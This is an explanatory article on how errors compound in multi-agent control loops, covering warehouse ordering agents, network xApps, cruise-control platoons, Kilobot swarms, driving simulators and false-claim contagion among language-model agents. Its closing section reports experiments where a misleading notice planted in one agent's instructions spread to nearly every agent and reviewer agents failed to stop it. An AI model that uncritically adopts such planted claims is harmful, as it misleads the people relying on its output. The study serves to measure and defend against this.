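In matrix form, the state is today's and yesterday's deviations, and the rows of A are (1, −k) and (1, 0).

1. Look for deviations that change by a constant factor z each day. Substituting them into the equation gives z² = z − k.
2. The solutions are z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. These are the eigenvalues of A.
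3. If k is zero or negative, one solution is at least 1. The agents either do nothing or push the wrong way, so the deviation doesn't fade.
4. If k is above 0 and at most 1/4, both solutions lie between 0 and 1. The stock settles without swinging.
5. If k is above 1/4, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers, which means that the stock swings. Their product is k and their magnitudes are equal, so each has magnitude √k. This is below 1 only if k is below 1.

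The stock therefore settles only when 0 < k < 1. The spectral radius is about 0.77 for one agent with k = 0.6 and about 1.10 for two agents with k = 1.2.

One day of delay halves the largest safe correction, from 2 to 1 times the deviation. The same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 0.62 for two days of delay and 0.45 for three, so at three days even a single agent that corrects 60% of the deviation would make the swings grow. The limit applies to the agents' combined correction, so each of n identical agents with day-old figures must correct less than 1/n of the deviation it sees.

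Neither agent has made a mistake by its own standard. If either department tested its agent alone, with the same day-old figures, the stock would settle. The test would not reveal k, because k depends on how many other agents are correcting the same deviation. A designer could restore stability by damping both agents' corrections or by letting only one of them order, although neither remedy would settle where the fault lay.

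### When the agents also learn

The agents described so far follow fixed rules. If agents adjust their rules from experience, each agent's environment changes whenever another agent changes its rules, because the other agents are part of that environment. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) cites a survey by Gronauer and Diepold that counts it among the fundamental challenges of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

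In the warehouse, this can keep the agents from settling on a rule. Suppose the stock figure is current again, so the ideal total correction is 100%, and both agents begin at 60%. Each eventually learns from its records that the other corrects 60%, and concludes that its own best share is 40%. Both switch on the same day. The total falls from 120% to 80%, so both learn that they should go back to 60%, and the cycle repeats. Each conclusion is correct for the period when the agent collected its data, but it is out of date as soon as the other agent switches.

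When three agents learn this way, the learning itself becomes unstable. If all three start at 40%, each sees the other two together correct 80% and moves to 20%. They then move to 60%, and next to −20%, which would mean ordering more parts when the shelves are too full. Each agent's distance from the ideal share of one third doubles at every step.

The result depends on how the agents learn. If two agents take turns, the first moves from 60% to 40% and the second then finds nothing to improve. If both move only halfway towards their new estimates, they reach 50% and stay there. But an agent that learns alone needs neither precaution, so a developer who tests it alone would have no reason to add either.

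### A stability budget for an agent that changes its own controller

A language-model agent in control of a machine may do more than fine-tune one number. It may also switch to a different strategy, call a slow planning tool or rearrange the steps of its own decision process. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse when a feedback loop remains stable under such changes. They distinguish five levels of agency, which they define as authority to change the controller while it runs:

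1. The agent carries out a fixed rule.
2. It adapts parameters and keeps a memory.
3. It switches between given strategies or tools.
4. It changes how its components connect, for example by inserting a planner.
5. It revises its goals or generates new designs.

The analysis uses a Lyapunov function, a number that behaves rather like stored energy. It is zero when the system is at its target and positive everywhere else. If it keeps falling fast enough, the system returns to the target. Suppose this number falls at a relative rate of at least γ while the agent changes nothing and acts without delay. Then γ is the stability margin, and each kind of change can use up part of it.

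| What the agent does | What determines the cost | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapts parameters | Speed of adaptation, ρ | L₁ρ |
| Revises goals or designs | Speed of revision, η | L₂η |
| Acts on old information | Longest total delay, τ | βτ |
| Switches strategies | Average time between switches, T₁ | ln(ν₁)/T₁ |
| Rearranges components | Average time between changes, T₂ | ln(ν₂)/T₂ |

L₁, L₂ and β measure how sensitive the system is to each effect. The terms for switching and rearranging are logarithms because each switch or rearrangement can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to ν. If the agent switches rarely, the function has time to fall again before the next jump. Eslami and Yu prove that the system returns to its target if the five terms add up to less than γ.

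Switching can cause instability even when every strategy is stable. In one simulation, Eslami and Yu used a system with two state variables and two control modes, each of which settles if the agent leaves it running. But each mode moves some deviations outwards for a while before it brings them in, and an agent that switches at the wrong moments can get the outward movement every time. The published matrices make this easy to check. An agent that alternates very quickly and spends equal time in each mode makes the system behave like the average of the two. Leaving out a smaller term for the effect of past states, that average has an eigenvalue of about +1.17 per second, so deviations grow. (When change is continuous, stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, instead of a magnitude below 1.)

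Their formula gives a minimum average time of 1.30 seconds between switches when there is neither adaptation nor delay. In the simulations, the boundary between stable and unstable runs was close to this, at about 1.2 seconds according to the text and about 1.35 according to a figure caption. If the caption is right, the system could be unstable slightly above the minimum that is supposed to guarantee stability, possibly because the researchers estimated the constants in the formula. As the delay increased, the agent had to wait longer between switches. Rearranging components had a similar effect in another simulation, where two control architectures were each stable but frequent switching between them made the system diverge.

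Eslami and Yu also combined adaptation, delay and switching in runs where γ was 0.609. With slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and four seconds between switches, the penalties were 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, which left a margin of 0.217. The system settled. With fast adaptation, a delay of 0.20 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, the penalties were 2.800, 0.500 and 1.971. The margin was −4.662, a sign that the system might diverge, and it did.

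The diverging run is weak evidence about the combination, however, because adaptation alone and switching alone each exceeded the budget. A better illustration, with the same constants, would be an adaptation rate of 0.4, a delay of 0.1 seconds and two seconds between switches. These contribute 0.32, 0.25 and 0.39. Each is within the budget of 0.609, but they add up to 0.96, so stability is no longer guaranteed. The system might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

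The framework covers a single agentic controller, and Eslami and Yu leave systems of several to future work. They note that different agents might control the adaptation speed, the delays and the switching, in which case no agent could check the budget alone, just as neither ordering agent can work out k. They suggest that the agents would need to share a budget or have a supervisor. The framework also has gaps for language models in particular, because the analysis sets the ambiguity of language to zero and, as Eslami and Yu acknowledge, the sensitivity constants may be hard to establish. Without those constants, an engineer can't use the budget to certify that a system is stable, though it is still a reason to be cautious about fast changes and long delays.

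### Control loops in mobile networks

Mobile phone networks run many control loops on the same equipment. One program may lower a base station's transmit power to save energy while another raises it to improve coverage. Combes, Altman and Altman (2012), in *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks*, observed that engineers had designed control loops like these as stand-alone units, although working networks would run several in parallel.

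Tall, Combes and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks*, analysed the problem with the same matrix method. In their model, each mechanism monitors one measure of performance and continuously adjusts one setting. A mechanism's stability when it runs alone depends only on its diagonal entry in the matrix, but the stability of all the mechanisms running together depends on the matrix's eigenvalues, which also reflect how each setting affects the other measures.

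Their simplest example has two loops at one base station. One adjusts how much radio capacity the station uses, so that the share of time in which users have too slow a connection stays at a target. The other decides how many users to admit, so that the average download time stays at a target. The two can drive each other as follows:

1. Too many users have slow connections, so the first loop adds capacity.
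2. Downloads become faster.
3. The second loop responds to the short download times by admitting more users.
4. The additional users share the capacity, connections become slow again, and the first loop adds still more capacity.

The system is unstable when the loops affect each other more than they affect their own targets, meaning the loop gain is above 1. Tall and colleagues calculated this for one set of traffic figures and found that the system was unstable at many operating points.

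The two network loops are unstable because they reinforce each other, so making both slower would only slow the drift. In the warehouse, weaker corrections would help because the ordering agents overshoot. A theorem by Tall and colleagues shows that two loops like those in the network can always be stabilised by changing how strongly each responds, without any communication between them. In this case, though, that requires reversing the direction of one loop. That loop would then be stable only in combination with the other, so testing it alone would wrongly suggest that the whole system is unstable.

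Tall and colleagues also simulated a larger network with 19 cells, in which each of the seven central base stations ran three loops: one to balance the load between stations, one to limit how often stations turned users away and one to control the power for data. Without coordination, the system was unstable. The busiest station's cell shrank to shed load, but its data power did not fall with it, so it interfered with neighbours whose cells had grown. Service failures almost disappeared at the busiest station and rose to the maximum at the others. With coordination, the loads evened out in under ten minutes, but the loops could not all reach their targets. When they gave the service-failure target 20 times more weight, the network came closer to that target but no longer balanced the load.

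Open RAN is a design for mobile networks in which operators can install control programs, called xApps, from different suppliers. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) notes that developers often build xApps in isolation and that xApps act on timescales between 10 milliseconds and one second. The standards distinguish three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same part of the network, as the capacity and admission loops do. An implicit conflict, in which the programs have no obvious connection, is the hardest to detect.

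*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct conflict produced on real equipment, with one base station and three Samsung phones. The station divided its capacity between a priority group and an ordinary group. Every ten seconds, one xApp set a split that favoured the group with more phones, and another set an even split. With one phone in each group, both programs set the same split. When a third phone joined the priority group, the first program gave that group about 58% of the capacity, while the second still gave it 50%.

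From then on, the programs kept overwriting each other's setting, and download speeds fluctuated. In one run, a phone's speed varied by more than a factor of two, which is more than the difference between the two splits would suggest. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second. In ten further runs, a conflict manager always rejected the second program's orders, and the standard deviation fell to 0.65, a reduction of 78%. Average speed was also slightly higher, but it varied too much between runs for this difference to mean much.

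The experiment shows conflict over real radio links, but not compounding. The first program calculates its split from the number of phones, and the second always divides evenly. Neither reacts to the fluctuating speeds, and nothing in their rules makes the fluctuations grow. The researchers also wrote both programs for the test. *PACIFISTA* (2024) covers a wider range of programs, including some trained by reinforcement learning. It tests xApps in a sandbox with a software base station and six user devices, and builds statistical profiles that help predict which ones will conflict.

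Some conflicts may need no intervention. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates 13 base stations and 117 devices, with one program that requests more power to improve coverage and another that requests less to save energy. A request for an increase of 1 decibel and a request for an equal cut cancel out. The paper's method predicts the signal strength at the next step, half a second later, and adds a margin for error. It leaves the requests alone if the signal would be strong enough even at the low end of that margin, and intervenes if it would be too weak even at the high end. In between, it holds back the power cut and waits for the next measurement, up to a time limit.

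In the simulation, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. The method also provides a statistical guarantee on signal strength, but the guarantee assumes that future prediction errors will resemble those from the calibration runs. A closed loop can break this assumption because the method's own decisions may lead the network into conditions absent from those runs.

Belter and Głąbowski propose a more general safeguard, a supervisory layer that would record the assumptions behind each decision and check them again before execution. In their example, an energy-saving program decides to switch off a radio carrier because traffic is low. Before the order takes effect, another program predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The first decision was reasonable when it was made, but the assumption behind it no longer holds, so the supervisory layer would reduce the carrier's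 power instead of switching it off.

This layer exists only as an initial architecture and a formal model, and the example is hypothetical. The check would also take time. In the fastest Open RAN loops, the decision, the check and the resulting action would have to fit into about 10 milliseconds. The number of pairs of programs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of programs. If the check slowed the loop, it would add to the delay that makes strong corrections unsafe. Belter and Głąbowski leave it to future experiments to measure how much time the check adds.

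## How errors grow along lines of vehicles and across groups of robots

In a lane of cars, a disturbance mostly travels one way, from each car to the one behind it, whereas in the warehouse and the phone network, the effects of an agent's action eventually came back to that agent. Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead and changes speed to keep that gap. If several cars with this system drive in a line and the first one slows briefly, each car behind it reacts to the change in speed of the car directly ahead. By the end of the line, the small dip in speed may have faded or grown into hard braking.

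### String stability

To find out which will happen, engineers divide the size of a car's speed fluctuations by the size of the fluctuations of the car ahead. The ratio depends on frequency, since a car may respond differently to a quick tap on the brakes than to a slow change in speed that lasts half a minute. A line is string stable if the ratio is never above 1 at any frequency, so that no car enlarges a speed disturbance.

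Suppose instead that each car enlarges a disturbance by a factor of 1.1. The leader slows by 0.5 metres per second, the first follower by 0.55 and the second by about 0.6. The tenth follower slows by 0.5 × 1.1^10, or about 1.3 metres per second, and the twentieth by 3.4. With a factor of 0.9, the tenth follower would slow by only 0.17 metres per second.

The condition has to hold at every frequency because a real disturbance is a mixture of fast and slow fluctuations. If the cars damp all of them except one, that one keeps growing and eventually dominates.

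A car can behave well on its own without being string stable. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in their review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, contrast string stability with local stability, which only requires a car to settle at its proper gap behind a leader at constant speed. In one simple model, the car responds only to the gap and takes a time τ to adjust its speed. It is locally stable at any following distance, but string stable only if it stays at least 2τ behind the car ahead. A car that takes one second to adjust would therefore need a gap of at least two seconds.

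### Road tests of cruise control

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, and the tests covered more than 1,200 miles in total. The researchers then fitted a mathematical model to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

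To check this result, they put seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled leader, each with its cruise control set to the shortest gap. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each follower braked harder than the one before, and the last dropped below 25 miles per hour, where its cruise control switched off and returned control to the driver. The dip in speed grew from 6 miles per hour to 25, an average increase of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a dip of only 21 miles per hour, so it understated the instability.

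Gunter, Janssen and colleagues also found string instability in an earlier test of a single electric car, but lines of moderate length could still damp some disturbances rather than enlarge them (*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, 2019).

Later tests mostly gave similar results. Korbmacher and colleagues describe one at the AstaZero track in Sweden, where five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and showed clear signs of string instability. A test of ten cars on a Hungarian track gave the same result. When seven cars drove almost 500 kilometres on public roads, lines of more than three or four became too unstable to continue safely. Donà, Mattas and colleagues warn in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (2024) that current cars may not even achieve platoon stability, a weaker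 requirement for a line of limited length, at short gaps.

The evidence on longer gaps is less consistent. An analysis of the OpenACC database, which combines several of these experiments, found that long gaps promoted string stability, whereas Gunter and colleagues found instability at both settings. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) describes the same split in earlier field studies, with some reporting better damping at longer gaps and others reporting growing oscillations.

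Human drivers are not string stable either. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people drove round a circular track at an even speed, and a traffic jam formed without any obstacle. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial cruise control often does worse than people, but Gunter and colleagues did not compare the two and caution that cruise control may do better. A car with a suitable controller can help. In a similar experiment with 21 vehicles, traffic became noticeably smoother once a single car switched to automatic control with a long gap.

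### What gap, delay and communication change

The model that Gunter and colleagues fitted explains why the cars failed:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − h × v) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − v)

Here v is the car's own speed, η is the gap at a standstill and h is the time gap in seconds. The constants k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. If measurements arrived without delay, the general condition for string stability that Korbmacher and colleagues give would become

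k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

A longer time gap and a stronger reaction therefore both help. For the car in the eight-vehicle test, at the shortest setting, k₁ was 0.052, k₂ was 0.338 and h was 0.819, which makes the left side 0.59. Across all 14 fitted models, the left side is between about 0.3 and 0.9, so none of them would be string stable even with instant sensors. With the same reactions, the test car would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to be string stable.

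Delay makes matters worse. The fitted values also give the largest enlargement per car at any frequency, with and without the sensing delay.

| Setting of the test car | Time gap | Sensing delay | Enlargement if there were no delay | Enlargement with the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.82 s | 0.95 s | 13% | 28% |
| Longest | 2.05 s | 0.99 s | 10% | 16% |

At the shortest setting, the worst case is a slow swing that repeats about every 35 seconds.

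Weaker corrections countered the effects of delay in the warehouse, but in a line of cars a weak reaction helps a slowdown grow. A car that responds gently lets the gap shrink and must then drive more slowly than its leader to restore it. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow response of commercial systems to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride.

Better controllers exist, at least in simulation. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) reused an AstaZero recording in which five commercial cars had produced growing stop-and-go waves. The simulation kept the leader's recorded speed but replaced the four followers' controllers, first with a standard design based on a constant time gap and then with a new nonlinear one. Both designs removed the waves, but the study did not test newer cars.

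With cooperative adaptive cruise control, cars also send each other their speed and acceleration by radio, so a follower learns of braking before its sensors detect a change in the gap. In a 2014 comparison that Korbmacher and colleagues cite, the same four cars were string unstable with ordinary cruise control and string stable with the cooperative kind.

*Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a test with four connected vehicles, in which each vehicle used data from the two ahead of it. To be string stable, a vehicle had to pass on no more than half of the disturbance from either of those two at any frequency. The controller met this limit with the response times measured on the real vehicle. But the line was short. If each of the three followers enlarged a dip by 3%, the total increase would be only about 9%, which would be easy to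 miss in a road test.

Communication shortens the safe gap between vehicles, but they still need one. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulated a line of communicating cars on a standard test cycle with aggressive driving. Disturbances grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds, but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds.

### Robots that count their distance from a source

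A car in a lane has one car ahead of it, but a robot in a group may listen to several neighbours and pass its own value on to several more. Gauci, Ortiz and colleagues (2017), in *Error Cascades in Collective Behavior*, studied what happens to errors in such a group. They used up to 1,001 Kilobots, cheap robots 33 millimetres across that exchange infrared messages. The robots stayed still and ran the gradient algorithm, a simple method for working out how far each one is from a source:

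1. One robot is the source and always sends the value 0.
2. Every other robot collects its neighbours' values for two seconds.
3. It takes the smallest value, adds 1 and sends the result for the next two seconds.

The source's neighbours arrive at 1, their neighbours at 2, and so on. In theory the values always become correct and stay correct.

The rule spreads low errors more than high ones. If a robot sends a value that is too high, its neighbours usually ignore it, because another robot supplies a smaller, correct one. A value that is too low is always the smallest, so every neighbour that depends on it adopts it and passes on a low value. Lost messages cause only high errors. Low errors are rarer and come from corrupted messages, misjudged distances or small bugs in the program.

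A low error also lasts longer as it spreads, because the robots don't start their two-second periods at the same time. One robot's wrong period can overlap two of its neighbour's periods and make both wrong. The next robot may then be wrong for three periods, and a robot i steps away may be wrong for up to i + 1 periods.

Gauci and colleagues turned this into a formula for robots in a single line. If each robot makes a low error in one period out of K, the share of time in which a robot g steps from the source is correct is

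P = (1 − 2α/K)(1 − 3α/K) … (1 − gα/K)

Each factor represents one robot nearer the source. The formula includes α because one robot's wrong period does not always make two of its neighbour's periods wrong. α was about 0.77 for these robots, which sent about eight messages per period. The formula gives the following shares of time in error.

| Steps from the source | One error per robot in 1,508 periods (about 50 minutes) | One error per robot in 4,629 periods (about 2.6 hours) |
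| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 15% | 5% |
| 50 | 48% | 19% |
| 100 | 93% | 57% |

As long as errors are rare, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the time spent in error, because twice as many robots can start an error and each error lasts about twice as long on average by the time it arrives. The T²ε bound for a learner that copies an expert grows with the square of T for a similar reason.

To test the formula, the researchers put 104 robots in a line and programmed them to send a value that was 1 too low at random moments. They used four error rates, from one period in 100 to one in 4,629, and ran five half-hour trials at each. The time each robot spent in error matched the predictions well at all four rates.

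They had found the problem in earlier trials in which they planted no errors. They packed the robots into a roughly square block with the source at one edge. Ten robots kept the correct pattern. With 100, low values occasionally swept outward from the source, but the group recovered before the next sweep. With 256 and 504, the sweeps began to overlap, and with 1,001 the pattern never settled. The cameras may have missed some errors, because the robots showed their values in six repeating colours, so a value that was 6 too low looked correct.

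More reliable robots would reduce errors, although Gauci and colleagues argue that improving individual reliability would achieve little. They calculate that in a group of 1,000, an error occurs somewhere every 2 seconds if each robot errs in one two-second period out of 100, and still every 3.2 seconds if each errs in one out of 1,000. But this calculation only measures whether a period contains any error, so it misses the fall in errors per period from about ten to one. By their own formula, making errors about three times rarer reduces the time in error at 50 steps from 48% to 19%, though a larger group would cancel this gain.

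In the line experiment, the number of robots in error grew, and so did the time they stayed in error. The size of the planted error did not grow, because each robot correctly added 1 to a value that was 1 too low.

### Why accuracy on recorded traffic is a poor guide

A cruise control has a few constants and the Kilobots follow a single rule, so engineers can calculate how errors spread. Learned driving models have millions of parameters, so developers have to test them instead. The easiest test to run is open loop, in which the model receives a recorded traffic scene and predicts its car's path over the next few seconds. The score is the distance between this path and the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the model's decisions, and the model has to respond to the results.

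A model can do well in open-loop tests and badly in closed-loop tests, or the reverse. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons. The open-loop test uses only situations that the human driver reached, so it misses distribution shift. It may penalise a good alternative, such as waiting where the human went first. The recorded cars also don't react, so one won't brake if the model cuts in front of it. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on how it turns a planned path into steering and braking.

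*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same driving systems. The closed-loop benchmark is Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react. Its driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

Among seven systems, distance from the human path correlated only weakly with the driving score, with a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. The system with the smallest error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score, 37.7, while the best-scoring system reached 65.9 with an error of 0.92. With only seven systems, a correlation of this size could easily be chance, so the result doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

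A newer open-loop score, NAVSIM, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score among eight systems. It checks a four-second planned path for problems such as collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. The study attributes this to excessive caution, which barely lowers the score over four seconds but leads to penalties for slow driving over a whole route.

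The study calls this a snowball effect and gives the hypothetical example of a car that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red phase and eventually runs out of time. This is plausible, but the study compares only final scores and does not trace any runs to check whether they failed this way. The systems also differed in sensors and training data, and a single system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

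Open-loop accuracy is a better guide to closed-loop performance when the systems are similar. The same study cites work at the self-driving company Waymo showing that, within one family of models, those with lower open-loop error consistently had fewer closed-loop failures. The test scenes also matter. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied scenes than older benchmarks, the model with the largest open-loop error was also the worst closed-loop driver, although the model with the smallest error was not the best.

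### Training drivers on their own mistakes

In the tests above, the learned model drives one car, but in traffic simulation a learned model may control every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, so one vehicle's deviation changes the situation for all the others. Developers use such simulations to test self-driving software and usually train the models in open loop, on recordings.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how realistic simulated traffic is. A model receives one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the simulated speeds, distances, collisions and positions on the road match the recording. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator with hand-written driving rules.

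DAgger would need an expert to correct thousands of simulated road users, and none is available. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) used recorded paths instead. Their model, SMART-tiny, chooses one of 2,048 short movements every half second. After training it in the ordinary way, they let it drive and taught it to choose, at each step, the movement that would bring it closest to the recorded path.

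Done naively, this made the model much worse. If the recorded car turned left and the simulated one goes straight on, the "correction" soon becomes a swerve across the junction. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the simulated cars near the recording. At each step, the program takes the model's K most likely movements and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded position. The model still trains on some of its own deviations, but only those from which a car could sensibly return to the recorded path.

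| Further training of the same model | Realism score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.7581 |
| More copying of recordings | 0.7590 |
| Own driving, always the most likely movement | 0.6361 |
| Own driving, random choice from the five most likely | 0.6478 |
| Own driving, closest of the five most likely | 0.7423 |
| Own driving, closest of the 32 most likely | 0.7616 |

In the challenge, the method raised the score from 0.7591 to 0.7702, ahead of a related model with 14 times as many parameters. The original model reached 0.7671 when the researchers tuned it equally carefully, so about 0.003 of the gain came from the new training and the rest from better settings.

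The method's benefit was clearer in a model that drives a single car. On a sample of 880 scenes, its collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2%, and it left the road about a third less often. Training the model further to copy recordings did not reduce collisions.

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, had SMART-tiny simulate a scene several times and rewarded the runs that contributed most to the realism score. This raised the score from 0.7824 to 0.7867 under the 2025 scoring rules, compared with 0.7856 for the method of Zhang and colleagues. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reached 0.7858 by alternating between copying and reinforcement learning. The differences are tiny, and RLFTSim's training reward came from the same measure used to evaluate it. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect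 that scores have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate.

A high realism score also doesn't guarantee safe driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a SMART-tiny model trained on its own driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more often than models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.725 at best.

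Eight seconds is also a short time for errors to build up. The test car's cruise control most amplifies swings that repeat about every 35 seconds, so a simulated line of cars with the same weakness could look realistic throughout the test.

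## How a false claim spreads between language-model agents

A language model may repeat another agent's false claim, reject it, correct it or build on it without comment. It may also respond differently the next time, unlike a Kilobot, which handles messages by a fixed rule.

Suppose three agents plan next year's purchases for the warehouse.

1. The research agent misreads a web page and reports that the manufacturer has stopped making a part.
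2. The planning agent receives this report in its context. It proposes to buy a substitute, and its plan doesn't mention where the information came from.
3. The reviewing agent compares the plan with the report, finds that they agree and approves the plan.
4. The research agent reads the approved plan. Its context now contains two other agents' messages that treat the part as discontinued, so it marks its finding as confirmed.

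The shared record now contains several statements that agree, but they all come from the same misread page. The reviewing agent was right that the plan matched the report, but both had the same origin, so their agreement was no evidence that either was true.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that make this process measurable. An agent adopts a false claim if its output implies the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. The planning agent meets the second condition even if its plan never says that the part is discontinued, so a search for those words would miss the adoption.

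A team is in false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted a false claim stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. This applies even if the agents never discussed the claim or voted on it.

Xie and colleagues also distinguish claims that contradict the facts from claims that contradict, or go beyond, the evidence an agent has received. The research agent's report is wrong in both ways. The planning agent's proposal is wrong only in the first way, because it had been told that the part is discontinued. A check that compares each agent's output only with its input would therefore catch the research agent's mistake but not the planning agent's.

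### A contagion model

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. For each agent i, s_i is the probability that it currently holds the claim. The transmission probability β is the chance that a message from an agent with the claim leads its reader to adopt it in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent with the claim drops it in one round. The model is

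s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. The chance that at least one incoming message convinces agent i is

f_i(t) = 1 − (1 − β × s_j(t)) × (1 − β × s_k(t)) × …

with one factor for each agent whose messages i reads. This assumes that every message is a separate attempt to convince the reader. In the purchasing example, the plan and its approval would count as two attempts, although both rest on the same web page.

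While few agents hold the claim, f_i is close to β times the sum of the senders' probabilities. The model then becomes linear, like the model of the two warehouses:

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s lists the probabilities for all agents, and I is the identity matrix. The communication matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 everywhere else. If ρ is the spectral radius of A, the claim's early growth factor per round is 1 − δ + βρ, so the claim spreads at first if βρ is greater than δ.

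When four agents all read one another's messages, each agent has three readers, so ρ is 3. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, an agent that states a false claim still holds it one round later with probability 0.975, and each of the other three has adopted it with probability 0.37. The expected number of agents holding the claim rises from 1 to 0.975 + 3 × 0.37 = 2.085, which is also the growth factor.

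If each agent instead starts with a 1% chance of holding the claim, the probability in the full model rises to 2.1%, 4.3%, 8.6% and 17% over the first four rounds and passes 50% in the sixth. Growth then slows because few agents are left to convince, and the probability levels off at about 97%.

In a group this tightly connected, recovery alone cannot stop the spread. Even if every agent dropped the claim after each round (δ = 1), the growth factor would be 1.11, because other agents' messages would reintroduce the claim faster than agents dropped it. With δ at 0.025, the claim fades only if β is below about 0.008. Keeping agents from adopting a claim therefore helps more than making them drop it later.

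### What the fitted values measure

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ for four arrangements of five agents, using 20 five-round runs per arrangement. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained that exact codeword. The spectral radii and growth factors in the table follow from the fitted values and the links between the agents.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Spectral radius | Early growth factor | Final share of agents |
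| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star: a central agent exchanges messages with four others | 0.670 | 0.000 | 2 | 2.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92% |
| Chain with some random backward links | 0.850 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73 | 0.98 to 2.45 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.370 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.455 | 98% |

The model's curves stayed close to the measured ones, with a typical error of about 3 to 7 percentage points. This is a weak test, because each fit adjusts two constants to match only four later rounds. The codeword had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to doubt it and no way to correct it, which may be why δ is close to zero. The experiment measured how readily agents copy a tag, which could be quite different from how readily they accept a false statement.

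β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on how the agents are connected. Xie and colleagues interpret it as the agents' own susceptibility, separate from the structure of the team, but then it should stay roughly the same across arrangements. Because it varies this much, an engineer could not measure β in one arrangement and use it to make predictions about another.

### Why a one-way chain escapes the criterion

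A false claim can spread between agents even when the growth condition, βρ > δ, isn't met. In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the messages of the agent before it, so the spectral radius, ρ, is 0 however long the chain is, and the condition fails. Yet in the experiment, 92% of the agents in the chain ended up repeating the codeword.

In a chain of agents, as in a line of cars, the spectral radius is the wrong test because a claim never returns to where it started. The claim can't grow forever, but it can still reach every agent once. How far it spreads depends on the probability β that each link passes it on. If β is 0.92 and each link has one chance, a claim gets from the first of five agents to the last with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%. In a chain of ten agents, it reaches the end about 47% of the time.

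A single backward link makes the spectral radius at least 1 and, with the fitted values, raises the growth factor from 0.98 to 1.83. But a smaller share of agents ended up repeating the codeword in the chain with random backward links than in the strict chain. Unless the random draw added no backward links, the criterion ranks the two arrangements in the wrong order. It serves as a warning about early growth in teams with loops, but it doesn't predict how far a claim will spread in a short run.

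### Planted claims in six frameworks

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents using six common software frameworks. In each team, they gave one agent standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did, with large differences between runs. The teams included agents assigned to review the others' work, but they did not reliably stop the claim.

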